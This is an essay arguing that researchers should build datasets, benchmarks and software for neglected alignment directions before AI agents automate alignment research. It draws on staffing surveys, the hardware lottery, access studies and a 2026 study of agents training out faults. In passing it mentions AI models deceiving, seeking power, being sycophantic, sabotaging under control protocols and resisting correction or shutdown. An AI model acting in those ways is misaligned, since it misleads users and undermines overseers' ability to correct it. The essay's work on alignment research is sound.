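# Building research infrastructure for neglected alignment directions before research is automated

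## The proposal and the background it needs

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. AI systems now carry out part of this research. They appear to do best where earlier researchers left datasets, working code, a literature, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some lines of alignment research have all of these resources, while others have almost none. The proposal is that human researchers should build the missing resources now, so that when AI systems do most of the research, they don't default to the lines that already have them.

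Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to reduce sycophancy, language models' tendency to flatter and agree with users. The agent can start within the hour. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue of the field, lists a benchmark for sycophancy (Tim Duffy's Syco-bench), a paper by Alex Irpan and colleagues on a training method to reduce it, and a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues of its effects on users. The agent changes the training, runs the benchmark, checks whether the score changed, and tries again.

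Suppose the laboratory then asks the same agent for progress on the learning-theoretic agenda, which attempts to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and specifies what it means for two of them to be aligned. Arb Research puts the number of people working on this agenda at three. Its entry for the agenda lists theoretical papers and forum posts, with titles like "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making", and none of the titles suggests a benchmark, a dataset or a piece of software. The agent can read the mathematics and try to prove a theorem, and a proof checker might confirm that the proof is valid. But the agent has no score for whether the theorem matters to alignment, and there are very few people it could ask.

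### Terms

A research direction is a line of work with its own question, methods and standards of success. Two examples are interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can find the truth more easily. The boundaries between directions are loose. Arb Research sorts alignment research into "agendas", and its staff admit that what unites an agenda may be a shared method, a shared aim, or only who works with whom.

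Research infrastructure means reusable things that make many later studies easier: software, datasets, benchmarks, trained models, compute, and agreements that give researchers access to models. A direct result is a theorem or experimental finding that bears on alignment itself. Some work is both, such as a proof that makes later studies easier by turning a vague worry into a precise question.

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human help, though people can still check its output. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system that does alignment research at the level of top human experts from "hand-off", where humans no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. A laboratory could have an expert-level system for some time without handing off.

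A neglected direction is one that receives less effort and equipment than its expected value would justify. Identifying one takes judgement, not just a count of the people working on it, because an unpopular direction may simply be a bad one. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry on the catalogue's website, describes a team of about 15 around the company AE Studio that looks for "good but overlooked" empirical ideas and builds prototypes of them. Anyone can roughly check whether an idea is overlooked, but calling it good requires an argument. AE Studio's own test is whether a method improves both alignment and capabilities. Someone who thinks the important problems are theoretical would choose different ideas.

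### Where the effort goes

The third edition of the catalogue covers the year to 30 November 2025. For most agendas it gives an estimate of full-time-equivalent staff, which counts two half-time researchers as one. A selection:

| Direction | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Nudge a model towards better outputs, mostly by further training | more than 500 |
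| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithms a trained network runs | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a network's internal activity into features people can interpret | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work out of possibly hostile models while preventing sabotage | 5–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process would work given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalize explanations of a network and use them to predict extreme behaviour | 1–10 |
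| Natural abstractions | Build a theory of how concepts form and translate between minds | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 3 |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue so that a judge can supervise them | none given |
| Agent foundations | Formalize agency, optimization and related ideas | none given |

The largest entry, iterative alignment, has over 150 times the staff of the learning-theoretic agenda. This ratio overstates the imbalance in one respect, because most of the people doing iterative alignment are on AI companies' post-training teams, and a company that sells a chatbot would pay for much of that work even if it had no interest in alignment. Comparing reverse engineering with the theoretical entries is fairer, and the staff ratio is still at least ten to one.

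The field can also be sorted by problem. *Orthodox Problems*, a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, matches research agendas to a list of core difficulties drawn up by the researcher known as davidad. It lists 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values and 6 that could help with corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown, which an agent with goals of its own has reasons to resist. The assignments are the compilers' best guesses about what an agenda would achieve if it succeeded, and an agenda can appear under several problems, so the counts show which problems researchers aim at more than how much effort goes into each.

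None of these numbers is very reliable. Arb Research says its staff are specialists in almost none of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information, and many of the ranges span a factor of ten. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the figures can't be summed to get a total. The scope is also a little wider than alignment research as defined above, since it includes tests of whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons. A reader reported in the comments that three titles listed for AE Studio's agenda did not exist, although their links led to real work, and that one listed critique did not exist at all. The compilers have since replaced the titles.

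Staffing ranges can be loose. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, gave a range of 1 to 10 staff for one formalization agenda, whose listed people included Alex Altair. In a detailed correction to the entry, a commenter put the average for the year at 2.

The compilers also say they try to include early and hard-to-read ideas but mostly fail, and end up capturing problems on which one can already write a paper. This biases the estimates against neglected work, because the directions with the least research infrastructure are the most likely to be missing. The estimates do support the claim that most of the visible effort goes to studying and adjusting current models, while several theoretical directions have only a handful of people each. They can't be used to rank the small directions against one another, and the blanks for debate and agent foundations don't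 mean that nobody works on them.

A direction can also have few staff but good equipment, or wealthy funders but little for an agent to run. Control has somewhere between 5 and 50 people, and Arb Research lists two test environments for it, ControlArena and SHADE-Arena. Unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, has 10 to 50 people and a software framework called OpenUnlearning. Debate has Google among its funders and a team at the UK's AI Security Institute working on it, but its entry lists only protocols, an experiment or two and a sketch of a safety argument. None of the titles appears to be a benchmark, though titles are weak evidence. Equipment is what matters for the proposal, and nobody seems to have surveyed it as Arb Research surveyed staff.

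### How far research automation has come

In August and September 2025 Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI systems first speed up the work of people who still oversee everything, then take over whole sub-tasks while humans keep the high-level direction, and eventually run complete research cycles on their own. The interviewers approached 182 researchers and recruited partly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the sample leans towards people interested in the question. The interviews are better evidence of how insiders expect automation to develop than of how fast it is happening.

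As of late 2026, the leading companies say they are well on the way to automating research. OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern", and Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its own models lead. Both are self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

People outside the companies can still learn a little by experimenting with the systems themselves. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes using an ordinary account to ask an AI system to train the largest language model it could, from scratch, in whatever environment it had. He gave it a single high-level prompt with no real detail, and it trained a small model without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated changes, apparently with some success. Conitzer concludes that current systems can carry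 out many of the necessary steps automatically, but adds that this doesn't show they can introduce radically new ideas. He also thinks AI systems already handle enough of the steps in building the next model to speed up the whole process, though humans are still needed for the rest.

He asked for a small language model, and training one may be the best-equipped job in machine learning. The text is public, the software is standard, countless tutorials explain the procedure, and the training loss shows progress throughout. An agent that does this easily has shown what it can do when these resources already exist, which is very little evidence of how it would do on the learning-theoretic agenda.

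Carlsmith expects the same unevenness inside alignment research. He is most hopeful about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proof, and less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking hard about it. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He also lists a shortage of data among the practical ways automation could fail. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback, and an AI system needs both to learn what good work looks like. If he is right, the infrastructure that a neglected direction lacks includes worked examples and expert gradings as well as software.

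Conitzer is more sceptical of automating alignment research. He welcomes help from capable AI systems, but regards full automation as close to a contradiction, because building the final automated researcher would itself be the last piece of alignment work that people do. He doubts they can do it well without a clearer idea of the scenarios they are preparing for. The same doubt applies to the proposal, since a benchmark built for the wrong scenario would lead automated researchers to pursue the wrong thing.

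### Five premises

The argument for building infrastructure now rests on five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. **Infrastructure steers research.** Researchers take up questions partly because the tools for them exist. Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software and not because it is better, is the best-known version of the thought. The premise is false if researchers pick questions on their merits and the tools follow, since the well-equipped directions would then be the ones that deserved it.

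2. **Automated researchers inherit that steering.** An agent with a broad instruction to make progress on alignment goes where it finds code to run and a score to raise. The premise is false if agents choose under-equipped questions about as often as a well-informed person would, and get somewhere with them.

3. **Some under-equipped directions are valuable.** At least a few of the thinly staffed entries in the catalogue, or directions missing from it, would repay much more work. This fails if the neglect mostly reflects sound judgement by people who looked at those directions and left.

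4. **People can equip them in time.** Somebody can turn the direction's question into datasets, software or precise problems before automated researchers do most of the work. It is false if the building takes longer than that, or if the question is so conceptual that anything measurable would be a bad proxy, a stand-in that agents could improve without touching the real problem.

5. **Doing so beats other uses of their time.** The same people could prove theorems, run experiments or supervise the agents that already exist. The premise is false if direct work of that sort is worth more, or if AI systems will soon build the missing tools so cheaply that waiting costs almost nothing.

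Carlsmith gives a reason to take the waiting option seriously. He argues that automated researchers who are good at empirical work could do a huge amount to help automate the rest, for example by testing and improving methods for evaluating AI output. On his view, the well-equipped directions would be automated first and then help equip the others.

Someone who gave each of the five premises an independent 80% chance of being true would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. But the premises aren't independent, because several of them depend on the speed of automation. If agents take over research quickly, the habits they inherit shape more of what the field does, so steering matters more, but people also have less time to build anything. If automation is slow, people have plenty of time and less reason to hurry. The last three premises also have to be judged separately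 for each research direction, since they could all hold for debate and fail for the learning-theoretic agenda, or the other way round.

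## How available tools steer human research

Tools can steer research even when every researcher behaves sensibly. Suppose two ideas are equally good, and a researcher has a year to spend on one of them. The first idea comes with working code, a dataset and colleagues who can help, so each experiment takes a month. For the second, she would have to build everything herself, so an experiment would take eight months. She can run twelve experiments on the first idea or one on the second. If she needs papers to get her next job, she'll probably choose the first, and so will most people in her position.

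The gap then grows, because everyone who works on the first idea leaves behind code, bug fixes and advice, so the next person's experiments take three weeks instead of a month. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a paper on how the choice of tests shapes machine learning, describes how a class of models improves once it becomes popular, as researchers do more follow-up work on it, adapt it to more settings and find better configurations. Anyone who now compares the two ideas is comparing one that hundreds of people have tuned with one that a single person got running last month. The second idea loses, and this looks like evidence that it was worse all along. The comparison may be accurate about how well the two work today, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they would work after equal effort, which is what someone choosing a direction for the next ten years wants to know.

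Toolmakers also respond to popularity. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, describe this loop in AI chips. Modern chips multiply matrices very quickly, so algorithms built out of matrix multiplication do well on them. Those algorithms come to dominate, and manufacturers design the next chips around them. Researchers even rewrite other problems as chains of matrix multiplications to take advantage of the chips and their software. Meanwhile, a different type of hardware attracts no users because it lacks support, and without users it gets none.

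This loop can be useful. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together for generative AI, calls the effect double-edged and notes that concentrating effort on what current machines do well can speed up progress. If a field has settled on the right idea, the loop helps it develop that idea quickly. It becomes a problem when the field settled on the idea for a bad reason, such as which machines happened to be for sale.

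### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that the available tools have repeatedly steered research in computer science. Her main example is neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI.

By her account, most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before anyone could use them well. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, a design that later became standard for recognizing images. Most of the field took about another two decades to accept deep neural networks, which have many layers, as promising.

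Hooker attributes much of the delay to processors. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which breaks up into many small calculations that a machine can do at the same time. The ordinary processors of the period (CPUs) worked through instructions one after another and fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel, so training a network with many layers quickly used up the memory bandwidth. Some researchers saw the problem early and argued in essays from the 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Companies and governments built unusual computers in those years, but they designed most of them for logic programming, the dominant approach to AI at the time. Thinking Machines, which made one of the best known, went bankrupt after its initial government funding ran out.

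The solution was the graphics processor (GPU), which was developed for video games. GPUs do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, as drawing moving images requires, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognize cats, and that a paper published a year later solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

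Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog. These programming languages handle logical rules well, which made it easy to program symbolic AI, an approach that tried to write down knowledge as such rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people working on them used low-level languages such as C++. Hooker thinks the long popularity of symbolic AI can't be separated from how well it fitted the tools. This case is closer to the situation in alignment than the processor case is, because the neglected directions mostly lack software, data and well-posed problems, which a few people can build without a chip factory.

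She also gives a more recent example, from a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard. Capsule networks are a computer vision design intended to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble recognizing rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance collapses on GPUs and other specialized AI chips, which weren't optimized for the operations they use. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have been better with suitable chips. The example is useful because it shows that while an idea is still competing with others, researchers can't tell whether it is bad or just unsuited to the available hardware.

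Historical cases give only limited support to this argument. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her cases are also chosen with hindsight, since people know that neural networks were a good idea only because the tools eventually arrived. Most ideas that lacked tools in 1985 may have been bad, and nobody would write essays about those. She also points out that a breakthrough usually needs several things to go right at once, and that it can fail if any one of them is missing. Supplying a single missing tool may therefore not be enough to make a neglected direction succeed, and it is hard to say how much of any particular failure was due to hardware.

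### Mice, satellites and a games console

A better test needs a tool that suddenly became cheaper or more widely available for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. If research then shifts towards using the tool, the easier access caused the shift. Economists and management scholars have found several such cases in other sciences.

The first involves mice. In the 1990s, biologists who wanted to study a gene's role in disease often needed a mouse engineered for the purpose, and making a new one took at least 18 months. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of the methods, Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required laboratories to report their progress every year, restricted informal sharing of mice, and entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product of the research. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that removed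 these conditions for academic researchers. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, could then distribute the animals under a simple, free licence.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, measured how research with the mice changed after the agreements. The creators of an engineered mouse announce it in a journal article, and researchers who use the mouse usually cite that article, so citations give a rough count of the research done with each mouse. The sample contained 2,171 such articles, of which 130 described mice covered by the agreements. The other 2,041 served as the comparison group. Most of these described "knock-out" mice, for which the University of Utah held a patent it never enforced. The economists compared the change in citations for the two groups over the same years, allowing for the age of each article.

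They found both more research and different research. Once new work had had time to be published, annual citations to the covered mice were 30% higher than expected from the comparison group. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later. Most of the increase came from senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while citations by senior authors who had already cited it rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The number of keywords that were new to work on a given mouse rose by 26%, while the number of familiar keywords did not rise.

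The two agreements also had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and after the agreement, citations to them rose by 120% in basic research journals and didn't change in applied journals. Researchers could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, but DuPont's claim on any resulting products was a problem for applied work. After the Onco agreement, citations rose by 57% in applied journals and didn't change significantly in basic ones. The Cre-lox figure comes from only 28 mice, so its exact size isn't very reliable, but the pattern makes sense because removing an obstacle helps the researchers it was blocking.

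A keyword counts as "new" in this study if it is new to a particular mouse, even if the topic is old in biology. Murray and colleagues also think that researchers put off by the licence had been doing other projects. Some of the growth may therefore have come at the expense of work on other mice, so the 30% is not necessarily a net gain for science. It is still evidence that tools steer research, since steering includes moving people from one project to another. In the 2016 published version of the paper, Murray and colleagues report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which free access might have discouraged.

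*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) did something similar for satellite images. Landsat is a US programme that has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. Between 1985 and 1995, a private operator sold the images for $4,400 each and banned buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study looked at three places and needed at least two images of each to detect change, so its minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of the images.

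The comparison group is less obvious here because the new terms applied to the whole world at once, so the researchers relied on differences in image coverage. Clouds and technical faults had left some places with many usable images by 1985 and others with few, and cheaper access should matter most for places with plenty of good images to buy. The researchers divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared the better-covered half with the rest. Relative to the poorly covered blocks, publications about the well-covered ones roughly tripled after 1995, and highly cited publications rose sixfold. Both increases were from a low base, since the average block had 0.15 publications a year and about 0.002 highly cited ones. Landsat research also grew disproportionately in a separate comparison with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

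The study has good evidence that research increased but weaker evidence that it became different, and its estimates of geographic diversity are descriptive rather than causal, according to a footnote. Teams with no earlier Landsat users introduced 3,982 new study locations after 1995, compared with 1,965 for teams that included an earlier user. They also introduced more new words per paper (2.49 compared with 1.73), which is a crude measure of new topics. Many of the newcomers came from poorer countries or lower-ranked universities, and they tended to study places near home. One new topic was a disease spread by a freshwater snail in China's Sichuan province. Western scientists with access to expensive satellite images may never have thought to use them to look for it.

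The third case is the Kinect, a motion-sensing accessory that Microsoft launched for its Xbox games console in November 2010. Hackers soon released free software that let other machines use it. Researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had previously written their own complicated algorithms to get usable data from cameras, and the Kinect did much of this work for them. Like the GPU, it came from the games industry, and its arrival was unrelated to researchers' plans.

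Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, estimated its effect on researchers in computer science and electrical engineering, again by comparing changes before and after the launch. They counted publications and citations, and used software that groups papers by content to track how far each person moved between topics. Researchers produced more, worked on a wider range of subjects, and moved further from their earlier work. Even specialists in motion sensing, whose work the device partly automated, benefited, though less than researchers from outside the area. One outsider who had worked on sound waves began detecting seizures in infants by combining audio and video, and one specialist moved into diagnosing malaria.

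### When better information narrows the search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) finds conditions under which more infrastructure makes research less varied, contrary to what the discussion above suggests. The title refers to the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. The paper focuses on data that shows one option to be good while a better one is still undiscovered.

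An invented game shows how such data can hurt. Three boxes contain prizes of 0, 6 and 10. Two players each choose a box in each of two rounds. Both can choose the same box without splitting the prize, and everyone sees what any opened box contains. If someone reveals in advance which box holds the 6, a player who opens one of the other two gets 5 on average in the first round. Everyone then knows where the 10 is, so she expects 15 over the two rounds. If the other player takes the 6 while she explores, and then the 10, he gets 16. Each would therefore prefer that the other explore, but if both take the 6 twice, they get 12 each and never find the 10. When nobody knows what any box contains, neither player has a safe choice, so any box they open in the first round gives them new information.

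Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the real experiment, which was preregistered, online in December 2024 and got a similar result. Telling participants the value of an enticing project reduced both their payoffs and the number of breakthrough discoveries. They attribute the drop to free-riding, in which participants leave the exploring to others and so produce less new data.

They then looked for the same effect in research on the genetics of disease. Humans share some genes with laboratory mice, and those genes are cheaper to study, so scientists collected data on them first. The economists could therefore use differences in early data that didn't depend on which genes mattered most. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where the early efforts had failed. A decent early lead apparently kept researchers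 from looking for a better one. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

This result is probably compatible with the other mouse study, where better access made research more varied, because the two groups of scientists received different things. The agreements with DuPont made it easier to study many questions without indicating which would be fruitful, whereas the early genetic data suggested a particular answer. Software and raw data for alignment research would usually be more like the engineered mice, while a benchmark with a published list of the best methods so far is closer to the genetic data. If so, somebody who equips one neglected direction and publishes respectable early results could draw people away from others that are just as neglected and might be better.

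Better tools don't always change what researchers study. Modern laboratory methods can measure the activity of nearly all human genes at once, so in principle a gene that nobody has studied costs no more to measure than a famous one. Researchers still write mostly about the famous ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* followed genes from these genome-wide experiments to the published results and found that researchers largely abandon the understudied ones when they write up their findings. The research team has since released an app that helps researchers identify understudied genes, which addresses a lack of attention more than a lack of equipment. The same could happen in alignment if people ran a new test for a neglected problem and then left the result out of the paper because they didn't know what to say about it.

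### What carries over to alignment

The three studies of access support the first premise, that infrastructure steers research. People changed what they worked on after access to Cre-lox mice changed in July 1998 and after the Kinect launched, even though the mice were no more scientifically interesting than before and the Kinect's launch date was unrelated to the merits of research on infant seizures. Tools are therefore at least part of the reason research goes where it does.

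It is much less clear how large a part tools play. In the staff estimates from Arb Research, well-equipped directions in interpretability have at least ten times the staff of several theoretical ones. An effect like the 30% in the mouse study would explain very little of that difference, though a tripling, as with Landsat, would explain more. But the mice and the images already existed, and the agreements only made them easier to get. Most neglected alignment directions have no comparable tools to make more accessible. Building the first usable tool for one of them is more like the arrival of the Kinect, and its effect could be much larger than that of easier access to an existing tool. It could also be close to zero if people stay away because they don't understand the question.

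There are other reasons to expect alignment to behave differently from mouse genetics. The scientists in these studies were mostly academics, who are free to choose their own projects, as both Murray and colleagues and Furman and Teodoridis stress. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, where managers have a say in which projects they pursue. Newcomers also accounted for much of the change in all three cases. Motion sensing could draw on engineers from neighbouring fields who had the skills and lacked only the sensor, but an outsider to the learning-theoretic agenda would need to learn a lot of difficult mathematics before any tool was useful. Nagaraj and colleagues mention life sciences research suggesting that access alone may not be enough, and that experience and resources can also matter.

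None of these studies shows that the newly opened directions were the best ones available. Murray and colleagues found a 41% rise in citations from leading journals, and the Landsat study found more highly cited papers, so the additional research wasn't worthless. But citations mostly measure attention from other researchers, which the feedback loop distorts. A tool that pulled a whole field towards a mediocre question would also produce plenty of well-cited papers. The case for more work on a particular alignment direction has to rest on arguments about alignment.

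The most common objection to worrying about how tools steer research is that good ideas eventually get the tools they need, as neural networks did. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a stronger version, which they associate with the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He holds that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power eventually win, and on this view deep learning dominates because it delivered results. Researchers also have some influence over their tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, partly to create a market for it. But the paper also cites Thomas Kuhn's point that the ideas already dominant in a field shape which new tools people develop, so fewer people make tools for an unpopular idea.

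Hooker argues that even if a good idea eventually succeeds, the wait can be very long, and that until then it looks just like a failed one. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never managed to build it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Other people had to rediscover his main ideas about a century later, once the tools existed. Neural networks took decades to succeed, and they did so thanks to a product made for gamers. There is no general reason to expect other ideas to get similar help. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and manufacturers need a use that will last for more than three years, so Hooker expects money to go mainly to ideas that already have a commercial use.

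Datasets and software libraries cost far less than chips, so a few determined people could build the tools that a neglected alignment direction lacks within a year or two. But several of these directions have no product attached to them, and no industry is likely to build their tools by accident. Delay may also do more harm than it did for neural networks, which researchers could pick up again thirty years later having lost only time. If AI systems do most alignment research within a few years, and developers rely on the results to decide whether to trust more powerful systems, a direction that gets its tools ten years late will produce results too late to inform those decisions. Automated researchers might shorten the wait by building the tools themselves, but only if they, or the people directing them, choose to work on a direction that still looks like a failure.

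## What automated researchers do with the infrastructure they find

The studies of mice, satellite images and the Kinect are about human researchers. AI agents might behave differently, since they don't need publications to get their next job and can write a lot of their own software. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how agents behave. Both used Claude models as the agents and come from people working with Anthropic, which makes Claude and so has an interest in the agents doing well. In both, people chose the problem and prepared the tests, and the agents chose the methods.

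### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could fix ten known faults in language models by changing the models' training. The faults included sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination and jailbreaks, in which the wording of a harmful request gets a model to comply. For each fault, the agents worked on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

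Four AI "librarians" first search the web for earlier work on the fault and compile a survey that gives each method's training objective, settings and steps for reproducing it. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work on the fault in parallel. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web again, ranks a few ideas, and writes up the top one as a short paper with at least five references. Once an AI monitor has approved the code, the agent gets about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result and the code to a forum that all five agents can read. This continues for 48 hours or until the scores stop improving. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

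Each fault has three to five benchmarks. For each one, the scoring program calculates the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents' training, and the optimum is the highest possible score, 1. If a model starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.7, it has closed 0.4 of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of their product when there are n of them. With fractions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.30 and the geometric mean is 0.25. If the last fraction were zero, the ordinary average would still be 0.27, but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent can't do well by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

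A further check tests whether an improvement carries over to new material, using a held-out benchmark that the agents never hear about. Another disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

Before any agent started, people read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and rejected the benchmark if its labels were wrong or it didn't really test the fault. Each benchmark also had to run within half an hour and leave room for improvement. The agents were therefore working in some of the best-equipped parts of alignment research.

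For all ten faults, the automated researchers' top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the fault in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The size of the improvement varied a lot, with the best method for deception closing 82% of the gap and the best for sycophancy closing about 26%.

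Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans got one attempt and never saw how their idea performed, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The geometric mean also puts one-shot ideas at a disadvantage, because an idea that improves two benchmarks but misses the third scores zero, and its author can't fix it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

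The study's blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the agents' work more accurately. Other researchers had already described each fault, built ways to measure it and published methods for reducing it.

### How closely the agents followed the literature

For each fault, the agents mostly tried variations on a single approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The most common approach differed from fault to fault, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the dominant literature on each fault led the agents to converge.

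They are probably right, but the percentages alone don't prove it. An approach can dominate the literature because it works, in which case sensible agents would choose it anyway. Chen and colleagues ran a better test for sycophancy by taking the literature away. Agents with a prepared survey but no internet access closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for agents with neither.

The difference of nearly nine points may not mean much. The standard set-up, with both the survey and the internet, closed only 23.3% of the gap, so taking away the internet seems to have raised the score by six points, more likely because of luck than because web searches did harm. Each figure comes from a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated the same set-up, the results varied by more than the differences between set-ups. The comparison also covers only scores, so it can't show whether agents without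 the survey tried different methods. Even if they used the same methods, the literature could still be the reason, because Claude presumably learned about much of it in training.

The available computing time also affected what the agents tried. Very few of their methods used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good behaviour over many attempts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of one GPU and 30 minutes. This is a small example of what Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

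In another experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the techniques the agents could use. When the agents could only train the model to copy example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could create any examples they liked. Chen and colleagues then also let them train the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself. Of the 151 methods that passed the check on general abilities, 127 used this new technique, and the best closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%. These are single runs too, but the differences are much larger than in the test of the literature survey.

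This is the clearest sign in the study that agents use a tool when someone makes it available, and that the tool can get them much further. Their instructions described what the rules allowed, which may have pushed them towards the new technique, but an agent working in a well-equipped direction would usually have documentation that does the same thing.

### Evidence against steering

The agents changed methods when another scored better. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began by mostly training the model on example answers, then switched to preference optimization around the middle of the run. With a benchmark and half-hour experiments, agents can correct a poor starting point in a day or two, whereas human researchers took decades to accept neural networks. The existing literature may therefore have little lasting influence where agents have a good score to guide them.

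Converging on one approach also didn't seem to hold the agents back. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into families and tracked how evenly the agents spread their attempts among them. Across the ten faults, this variety stayed flat or declined slightly while scores kept rising, and how broadly agents explored didn't predict how well they did. The runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, and Chen and colleagues describe this exploratory phase as the productive part. But there is no sign that settling on an approach afterwards hurt the agents' scores much. That may be because the standard approaches to these faults work fairly well. A narrow search would do more damage in a research direction where the standard approach is wrong.

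The agents were also no more conventional than people. Three Claude models rated how far each idea departed from earlier work, on a scale from 1 to 100. The winning agent methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the honest answer it gives when nobody is pressuring it. AI models may be poor judges of novelty, particularly in other AI models' ideas. Still, the second premise compares agents with a well-informed person, and this evidence suggests that the literature influences both about equally.

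Chen and colleagues required novelty in two extra runs, where an agent could train a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking. On the benchmarks, the novel method beat the ordinary one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than the untrained model. With one run per fault, it is hard to say whether novelty helps on average. The agents' habits can't be very deep, though, since a simple filter changed them this much.

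The strongest evidence against the proposal seems to be that guidance from human researchers didn't help. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea, which the agents had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it. These runs performed about the same as 30 in which the agents chose their own approach. The researchers also gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, hoping to broaden the search, but this didn't help either. They measured the variety of recent methods in bits, from 0 if all the methods belonged to one family to 3 if the agents used all eight families equally. Agents with different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for agents who shared an idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both groups were near 0.4 by the second half of the run.

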